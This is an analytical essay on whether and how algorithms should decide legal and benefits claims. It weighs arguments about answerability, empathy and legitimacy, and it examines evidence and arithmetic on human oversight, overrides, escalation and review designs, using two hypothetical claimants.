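Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued for "role-reversible" judgement in 2019. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, summarises their view as the claim that in a democracy, whoever passes judgement under the law ought to be subject to it. This claim conflicts with the second premise, that the values at stake are all qualities of the decision. Being subject to the law is a fact about the decider, so improving a machine's answers could not make the machine subject to the law.

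The practical reason to want role reversal is that an official who expects to be 82 one day has a motive to ask which reading of "safely" she could live with. A machine that arrived at equally considerate readings would meet that concern just as well. The other reason is equality. Aristotle thought a good citizen should know both how to rule and how to be ruled, and people may reasonably object to power over them that nobody could ever use on its holder. Tasioulas defends a related value, reciprocity, in which officials and citizens guide their conduct by the same law and answer to it. He suggests that juries widen this relationship by letting ordinary people judge.

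Role reversal is hard to define in a way that includes the right people. An American immigration judge will never have to apply for asylum in his own court, and a man may decide claims for maternity pay. If a decider must literally be able to end up in the claimant's position, these people fail the test along with the machine. If imagining that position is enough, the test is about how well a decider understands claimants, and a machine might pass it. A better definition requires only that the decider lives under the same legal system as everyone else and can lose a case in it. That includes the judge and excludes the machine, but it does not explain why being subject to the law in other matters, such as parking fines, makes someone fit to decide who may stay in the country.

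A tax official could receive a late-filing penalty herself, but this makes no difference to Mr Ellis, because she has nothing to decide in his case. But it does matter to him that the legislators who set the penalty at £10 a day must also pay it when they file late. Role reversal is more important for Mrs Novak, because someone has to decide how much risk an old person should put up with. But the people who set a program's threshold will also be subject to it when they are old. So her objection to a machine would have to be that those people never considered her in particular.

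### Someone who answers for the decision

Tasioulas opens his chapter with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. Slave doctors work by trial and error and prescribe treatments to other slaves without listening to them or explaining the treatment. Free doctors treating free patients learn from them, explain the illness and prescribe nothing until the patient agrees. Tasioulas compares the slave doctor to a system trained on past data, and argues that the free patient gets something valuable besides the cure.

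In law, part of that extra value is answerability. A human judge has committed herself to following the law, to making her decisions fit it, and to this particular decision as the one it requires. She could have done otherwise, so the losing side can hold her responsible. Tasioulas believes this has value even for someone who thinks the ruling is wrong, which helps to explain why people want a court hearing even when they expect to lose. In his view, current machines cannot commit themselves to anything because they cannot consider whether to follow the law at all. Like role reversal, this is an objection to the second premise, because answerability is a relationship between two people and not a quality of the text that one of them receives.

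The law professor Eugene Volokh takes the opposite view, arguing that "what matters is the result, not the process". He would accept a machine judge whose opinions persuade a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions do. He values a judge's oath and sense of responsibility only as means to fair and sound results. Defenders of machines can add that someone is always responsible for a program, because people chose to build and use it. Tasioulas accepts that this responsibility is important but distinguishes it from a judge's. Designers answer to everyone the system affects, for results they often did not foresee, whereas a judge answers to one person for one decision that she actually made.

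Mr Ellis only needs someone to be responsible for the system. If he thinks £10 a day is too harsh, he should complain to the legislature, and if the program has miscounted the days, an officer in charge of it can correct the count. But Mrs Novak might want to ask, "Why did you think I could manage?" The head of the department could tell her why the authority adopted the program, but couldn't answer her question, because no person had formed a view on whether she could manage.

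How much a claimant gains from having a human decide depends on how the benefits office works. Tasioulas writes about judges who hear both sides and publish their reasons under their own names, whereas a benefits official may be a stranger who spent 12 minutes on the file and whose name is not on the letter. Tasioulas answers the objection that real judges fall short by saying that human adjudication could at least do better, which gives people something to hope for. This reply would be more convincing if the office let claimants speak to whoever had decided their claims. He also accepts that, in some areas of law, a large enough gain in consistency or speed could outweigh the procedural values he defends.

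### Empathy

In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2021) argues that responsible automation could serve two traditional aims of American administrative law, expert decisions and democratic accountability, better than officials do. He fears a loss of empathy, although he warns against overstating how much of it existing bureaucracies have. He wants agencies to make sure that people can still deal with a human being, have their say and hear someone acknowledge their predicament. Automation could free officials to do this. For example, the US Veterans Administration adopted an algorithm to identify patients at high risk of suicide because its psychiatrists were poor at it, but a person can still telephone the patients it identifies.

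This version of the argument is compatible with all the premises of the better-decision argument. It adds a second duty, to provide somebody who listens, and that person need not be the one who decides. Someone who thinks the decider herself must feel for the claimant makes a stronger claim and rejects the second premise.

Separating the two roles works well for Mr Ellis. Suppose he filed late because his wife was dying. The law allows no exceptions, so a sympathetic person on the telephone could not cancel the £120, but she could tell him how to pay in instalments and spare him another demand in the week of the funeral. If that seems inadequate, the fault is in the law's lack of exceptions, and a human decision-maker would have to apply it too.

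For Mrs Novak the two roles are harder to separate. She worked out what independence meant to her by talking, so listening to her was part of determining what she needed. If the listener cannot get what she says into the decision, she will be heard but still receive the wrong care. Assessors using Australia's aged-care tool are in roughly this position when they type notes that the algorithm ignores. In cases like hers, Coglianese's proposal should therefore also require that the listener be able to add to the facts and have the claim decided again.

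### A ruling that matches word for word

Suppose that, for any possible file, a machine would write the same letter, word for word, as the best official in the country. If the doctor's letter did not mention dizzy spells, the official's decision would change, and the machine's would change in the same way. The third premise of the better-decision argument is then true by stipulation. The argument from explanation also loses most of its force, because the machine's decisions depend on the same facts as the official's. If Mrs Novak is still missing something when the machine writes to her, it cannot be anything the official's letter would have contained.

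Avery asks whether rules and rulings that a machine produces can have the same legitimacy as human law, even when the words are identical. He calls this the "hard" problem of artificial legal intelligence, borrowing the phrase from the philosopher David Chalmers, who used it for the question of why brain activity comes with conscious experience. Avery's "easy" problems, which include bias and secrecy, may be extremely difficult in practice, but people can at least picture what a solution would look like.

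Avery collects two kinds of argument that machines cannot judge cases. In the first, law consists partly of people deliberating together and justifying themselves to one another. The meaning of a word like "justice" is never finally settled, and each ruling adds to the argument about it. On this view, a machine that issues text without taking part in that argument would produce something that only resembles law. In the second, moral judgement requires a first-person point of view. The law professor Joshua Davis argues that a judge has to evaluate reasons, endorse them and live with them, which requires a conscious being whom others can blame.

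Arguments in the second family often rely on John Searle's Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses an English rulebook to match incoming Chinese characters with outgoing ones. His answers convince people outside that he understands Chinese, but he does not. Searle concluded that processing symbols is not enough for understanding. Daniel Dennett suggested that human consciousness may itself be something of an illusion created by the brain's information processing, which would make the gap between people and machines smaller than it looks. Avery answers that people at least live inside the illusion, treating reasons as their own and accepting praise and blame. He leaves open whether machines could come to do the same.

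To show how identical things might differ, Avery imagines two indistinguishable apples. One strikes you as food, but the other does not strike you as edible or worth keeping. He suggests that you would conclude the second was not really an apple, unless something else explained the difference. With rulings, though, knowing which one came from a machine does explain the difference. Someone who has been told that a real apple is made of wax will not want to eat it either, even though it is still an apple.

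A better comparison is with a train timetable and a letter of apology. The timetable is equally useful whoever compiled it, but the apology is worth little if the person apologising never saw it. Mr Ellis's penalty notice is like the timetable, while Mrs Novak's letter is like both. The letter promises or refuses her a carer, and that outcome is the same whether a person or a machine decided. But if it says "I have considered your circumstances and believe you can manage", it also implies that somebody has thought about her life, which is false if a machine decided. The authority could avoid misleading her by stating that a machine made the decision, but then the letter would no longer match one written by a person.

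Identical wording does not prove that Mrs Novak has received everything of value. Even if something is missing, the state may not owe it to her, just as people can value a handwritten reply from a minister without having a right to one. A right would need a further reason, and the best candidate is that the authority is using its power to tell her how much risk she must live with. That reason does not apply to Mr Ellis, and it would be weaker for Mrs Novak if she could take the machine's decision to a person who was free to change it.

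### What people accept

Avery has tested whether people react differently to identically worded rulings depending on how much of the work AI did. Participants read about a court deciding what counts as a permitted use of a public park. In one version, the judges did all the work themselves. In another, AI helped with the research. In a third, AI did the research and wrote the opinion, and the court merely approved it. Participants then judged the ruling's moral authority, its power to influence moral beliefs, and how well it reflected what society thinks acceptable.

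Participants rated the ruling significantly lower on all three when AI had researched and drafted it. Ratings fell less when AI had only helped with the research. Avery found a similar pattern when he repeated the experiment with legislation. The research result is more surprising because the judges had still made the decision and written the opinion. It suggests that agencies cannot rely on a human signature to preserve public respect for a decision that software helped to prepare.

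These experiments are weak evidence about benefits offices. Avery notes that such studies are few, rely mainly on surveys, and have modest samples. His participants read about somebody else's dispute, had no stake in it, and knew exactly what the AI had done. A claimant waiting for care might put more weight on the result, or on getting it this month. Avery also considers the objection that courts and lawyers already use AI widely without any measurable fall in public trust. He replies that adoption is still early and much of it is out of public view.

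Other evidence points the same way but is more anecdotal. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami reports that offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge to an algorithm even when they know that the human may make more mistakes. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein treat the preference for a human decision-maker mostly as a psychological obstacle to introducing algorithms. Tasioulas thinks the offenders have noticed something of real value: the respect involved in having another person judge them and take responsibility for the judgement.

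The experiments cannot settle that disagreement, because they measure what people accept, and people can be wrong about what they are owed. If a survey found that the public gave less weight to rulings by women judges, it would not follow that claimants had a right to a male judge. People can also accept decisions they should reject, for example if they trust an unfair score because it came from a computer. Attitudes may also change, but even if everybody grew used to machine rulings within twenty years, Tasioulas's argument about answerability would be no stronger or weaker than it is now.

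An agency still has practical reasons to care whether people accept its rulings, since those who think a ruling has no authority may be less willing to comply with it. But the agency could probably eliminate the effect Avery found by not telling anyone about the software. People would then respect the rulings as much as human ones, and claimants would have lost the chance to object.

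## How the work can be divided between officials and machines

Many governments that let software influence important decisions also require a person to oversee it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts that call for such oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of them assume people can tell an algorithm's good results from its bad ones, and that nobody has shown people can do this.

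London police officers judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. In experiments, explaining an algorithm's advice did not help people use it better, and sometimes led them to trust wrong advice more. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Green also cites the old puzzle that organisations adopt a machine because it outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to check it. Much of this evidence comes from laboratories, police forces and courts, not benefits offices. Some of it also points the other way. For example, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

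Oversight that doesn't work can be worse than none if it makes a flawed tool look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending, at sentencing, but required that they use their own discretion and be shown a list of warnings about the score. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green objects that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, it is safe only if judges can recognise its mistakes. The warnings probably do not help them much. Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, cite an experiment in which the same warnings had no significant effect on people's decisions.

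A duty of oversight can also shift blame onto junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

### Justifying a tool before using it

Green would make an agency justify a tool in writing before adopting it, and would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police. For other uses, Green would base the tool's role on how far the agency can trust it and how much discretion the decision needs, where discretion means judgement as well as legal freedom. A tool could make most decisions that need little discretion if it is trustworthy, but should have no part in decisions that need a lot if it is not. In the remaining cases, people should decide alone unless careful research shows that the tool helps them.

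Mrs Novak's authority could therefore automate the check on her savings, but would need evidence before it gave officials a score for whether she manages safely. It would get that evidence by testing the score with laypeople and then with its own officials. The public or an elected body would have to approve the authority's report, as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, does for surveillance technology.

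Green's proposal makes the leaders who choose a tool responsible for that choice, and public scrutiny might have exposed Arkansas's badly programmed home-care formula before anyone lost hours of care. But the proposal does not apply the same test to officials who work without a tool. If they get 20% of claims wrong, they will keep making those errors while an authority spends two years proving that a tool helps them.

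### Overriding the wrong results

Later research on courts suggests that people err more by rejecting algorithmic results they should accept than by following algorithms too readily. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the evidence and finds little sign that judges rely too heavily on risk scores. Imai and colleagues tested pretrial scores across 1,891 cases in the first randomised trial of its kind in a working court. Decisions made with the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of decisions made without it.

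Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could override an algorithm. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had picked cases to override at random. On average, misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had released the same number, according to the NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. The other 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm. They seem to have made better use of facts it did not have, such as aggravating circumstances, while weaker judges jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which hardly predicted misconduct. This explanation is tentative because the sample included only 62 judges.

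In a Swiss experiment reported in *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked people to predict American pupils' mathematics results and let some of them adjust a recommendation first. The adjustments made the predictions less accurate. Participants were also less likely to adjust a recommendation when its error was large than when it was small.

An official's decision to override a tool may be good even if it makes the prediction less accurate. Virginia gave judges a tool that recommended sentences, and *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that young people would have received longer sentences if judges had followed it. Judges systematically departed from the recommendations, which limited that harm but also some of the tool's benefits. A study that measured only reoffending would count leniency towards young people as a mistake.

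### How a score changes the rest of the decision

Solove and Matsumi question what they call the "Better Together Argument", that people and machines decide better jointly than people do alone. They argue that when an agency combines human and machine judgement, measurable facts displace other considerations. An official who sees a score for Mrs Novak's risk of falling may think mostly about falls and less about whether she can bear a series of strangers in her bedroom. Officials may also argue about whether the score is accurate rather than about how much risk the statute tolerates.

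Green cites experiments that support part of this. When judges, law students and laypeople saw a risk score in simulated cases, they gave risk more weight relative to other considerations, apparently without noticing. The experiments don't show that the new weighting was worse, since people may have given risk too little weight before. Solove and Matsumi also assume that a machine needs facts in numerical form. A language model can read Mrs Novak's account of her mornings, but if it turns that account into a score out of ten, the official is in the same position as with a machine that needs numbers.

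### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an authority's software decides 10,000 claims and gets 300 wrong. Officials review every result. They correct 120 of the errors (40%) but wrongly overturn 97 of the 9,700 correct results (1%), which leaves 300 − 120 + 97 = 277 errors. At 12 minutes a file, the review takes 2,000 hours to reduce the total by 23 errors, or about 87 hours for each.

| Errors before review | Errors caught | Correct results overturned | Errors after review |
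|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 40% | 1% | 277 |
| 300 | 80% | 1% | 157 |
| 300 | 40% | 2% | 374 |
| 1,000 | 40% | 1% | 690 |
| 100 | 40% | 1% | 159 |

Review reduces errors only when *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*, where *e* is the software's error rate, *c* is the share of errors that reviewers catch and *w* is the share of correct results that they overturn. For the authority in the example, *w* has to stay below about 1.2%. If the software improves until it gets only 100 claims wrong, *w* has to stay below 0.4%, so reviewers whose *w* is between those limits would start adding errors overall, even though they review as well as before. Most of the bail judges' overrides were no better than random ones. Officials who overturned 1% of the original results at random would correct 3 errors and create 97.

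The totals also don't show how serious the remaining errors are. If 100 of the 300 errors are serious, and reviewers catch 20 of those and 100 of the 200 minor ones, the final total is still 277, but 80 serious errors remain. Sele and Chugunova's results suggest that this is a real risk.

Counting every error equally makes some reviews look less useful than they are. If a wrongful refusal does four times as much harm as a wrongful grant, and all 10,000 results are refusals, review reduces the harm from 1,200 units to 817 (180 wrongful refusals at 4 each, plus 97 wrongful grants). If all the results are grants, the same review increases the harm from 300 units to 568, because each correct grant that reviewers overturn becomes a wrongful refusal.

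### Automating grants but not refusals

That difference is the best argument for letting software grant claims but leaving refusals to officials. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, uses a version of this design for visitor visas. Its three models sort applications and automatically approve the eligibility part of straightforward ones, but according to IRCC's *Question Period Note*, none of its AI tools can make or recommend a refusal. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* explains that an officer still decides whether the person is admissible and makes the final decision. The officer can therefore still catch a mistaken approval by the software, which would not be possible with a benefit that software paid out directly.

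The usual failure is that only people with simple cases benefit. At a hearing on a federal audit of IRCC, a witness said that only applicants who met the tool's criteria had received faster decisions (openparliament.ca, 2023). The department had not yet moved staff to the other applications.

Officials may also treat a claim less favourably because the software did not grant it. If 7,000 of 10,000 claimants qualify and the software correctly grants 5,000, only 40% of the remaining claimants qualify. An official who knows this may start to expect to refuse claims. In an assessment of a tool that sorts applications, IRCC (2023) said that it trains officers not to let the sorting influence them. The US Social Security Administration took a stronger precaution with a model that predicted which appeals would succeed. It dealt with likely successes sooner but did not show adjudicators the predictions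 (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*).

People who learn which answers lead to automatic approval may give those answers even when they are untrue. IRCC keeps its rules secret for this reason, according to its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faults in the rules.

### Splitting the work by question

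Software could establish Mrs Novak's age, address and savings, and an official could then decide whether she manages safely. This leaves the disputed question to someone who can consider her whole situation. Meehl advised nearly the reverse, which was to let a formula combine the evidence. His advice suits predicting falls better than deciding how much risk is acceptable.

The division of work fails if officials stop questioning the facts they receive. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) analyses how this could happen with Avola, a tool that applies benefit rules and leaves the final decision to a caseworker. Caseworkers may trust Avola because it seems only to implement the law. They could then miss an error caused by a faulty database, for example, and refuse a benefit to someone entitled to it. The analysis does not measure how often this happens.

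An agency can test whether officials are weighing cases themselves even when nobody knows the right answer. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), which concerns university admissions, proposes checking whether a different score would change the decision about the same person. If a small change in a score often reverses the outcome, the software has more influence than the formal division of work suggests.

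### Recorded reasons and escalation

Allegheny County requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for any override. The purpose is to discourage weak overrides and leave a record of the others, but Green lists this among the measures that still need testing. In the authority's 10,000 claims, a requirement that prevented 60 of the 97 bad overrides and 30 of the 120 good ones would reduce errors from 277 to 247. If it prevented half of each, errors would rise to about 289.

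Officials may give up good overrides first, because agreeing with a machine already protects them from blame. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 40% more common. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging to the judge. Requiring officials to justify only their overrides would add to the pressure to agree, as it seems to have done in Poland's job centres.

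An escalation route sends only unusual claims to an experienced official, as Australia will soon do for some people with complex conditions. If the authority escalates 1,000 of its 10,000 results, and these contain 200 of the 300 errors, the same reviewers will catch 80 errors and overturn 8 correct results. That leaves 228 errors, fewer than if they had reviewed everything, and takes a tenth of the work. If the 1,000 results contain only 30 errors, as a random selection would, about 298 errors remain.

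Choosing the right claims to review therefore matters more than reviewing many. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) similarly concludes, from an experiment on how to route software outputs, that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers, though it did not observe any reviewers at work. Selection typically fails when a claim looks routine but isn't, such as the one from the woman who sleeps in an armchair.

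### Recording the official's view first

If an official has to record a decision before she sees the machine's, she cannot simply adopt it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this order with 150 people in Spain, who read testimony from three criminal cases and judged how likely each defendant was to be guilty. In the one case where a supposed AI contradicted the testimony, 66.2% of those who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the AI's answer. But in the two cases where the AI was right, 35.1% of those who judged first got both right, compared with 63.2% of those who had already seen its answers.

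These figures show how good and bad advice affects people, but they don't test the design, because the people who judged first had not yet seen any advice. Once they had seen the AI's wrong answer and could respond to it, only 43.2% gave the right answer, which was not significantly better than the 34.2% in the other group. An earlier experiment by Green and Chen was more encouraging, because the most accurate people were those who made a prediction both before and after seeing the algorithm's prediction.

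The official's first view would be more useful if the authority kept it and sent any disagreement with the software to a second official. Suppose officials get 80% of claims right on their own, the software gets 97% right, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 2,180 of the 10,000 claims, including 240 of the 300 that the software gets wrong. But the errors will often be related, because a missing doctor's letter misleads both. The authority would also save little time, since officials would still have to decide every claim.

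### Deciding a random share unaided

Requiring officials to decide a random 5% of claims without the software would cost less. Every 10,000 claims would include 500 unaided decisions. If the authority then established the right answers, it could estimate officials' accuracy to within about 3.5 percentage points, which is enough to detect a fall from 80% to 70% but not to 78%. Measuring the skilling effect would also require officials who had never used the software. An official with forty files a day would decide two of them unaided, but nobody knows whether that is enough to maintain a skill.

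At the same accuracy rates, 100 of the 500 claimants in the sample would get a wrong decision, compared with 15 if the software had decided. The authority could prevent many of these errors by running the software after the official has decided and having a colleague review any disagreement before the letter goes out. It would also have to keep officials in the sample even during backlogs, when they are most likely to be relying on the software.

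### Software that checks officials' drafts

The Social Security Administration's Insight software checks officials' decisions, which reverses the usual arrangement. Staff who handle disability appeals developed it, and the agency has used it at the appeals level since 2017 and for hearings since 2018. Insight extracts the findings from a written decision and looks for roughly 30 kinds of problem. It can detect, for example, that a decision cites an age rule that does not fit the claimant's date of birth. According to Glaze and colleagues, Insight does not decide any part of a claim or recommend how to fix a problem.

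The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019) reports an internal study of about 50,000 cases. Analysts who used Insight to review judges' decisions recorded 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who did not. Superiors returned 12.6% of Insight users' cases for more work, compared with 21.5% of other analysts' cases, and Insight users took 4.7 fewer days per case. Using Insight was voluntary, so more careful analysts may have been more likely to choose it. About a fifth of the 274 users who answered a survey did not find its warnings accurate. The auditors could not determine whether hearing offices that used Insight had fewer decisions sent back on appeal, because the agency had not kept the necessary records.

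Insight protects judgement better than a recommendation does, because the person has already reached a view by the time its warnings appear. But a decision can be wrong even if it is consistent and cites the right rules. A draft that refuses the woman in the armchair because she has not fallen would pass every such check. A current language model could also compare the draft with the whole file.

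### Where accuracy and judgement conflict

| Design | Mainly protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic grants, human refusals | Accuracy, by preventing wrongful refusals | More wrongful grants |
| Software for facts, officials for weighing | Judgement | Less consistent results |
| Overrides with recorded reasons | Accuracy, if they deter mainly bad overrides | Fewer justified exceptions |
| Escalation | Both, if the right claims reach an official | Unusual claims that look routine get no attention |
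| Official's view first | Judgement | Time |
| Random unaided share | Judgement, and knowledge of how good it is | More errors now |
| Checks on drafts | Accuracy, without replacing judgement | Attention drifts to what the software checks |

The conflict is sharpest over overrides. The bail evidence suggests that an agency that cares only about accurate predictions should let very few people override a good algorithm, perhaps only those whose past overrides have turned out well. But the agency can identify those people only where later events show who was right. Later events cannot show which officials are good at deciding how much risk an old person should live with, so restricting overrides of those decisions would remove judgement without any known gain in accuracy.

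The two aims conflict less if officials can spend the time saved by automation on harder claims. For example, if software grants 5,000 straightforward claims that used to take officials 12 minutes each, they gain 1,000 hours. They could use that time to make 500 two-hour home visits, enough for one in ten of the remaining claimants.
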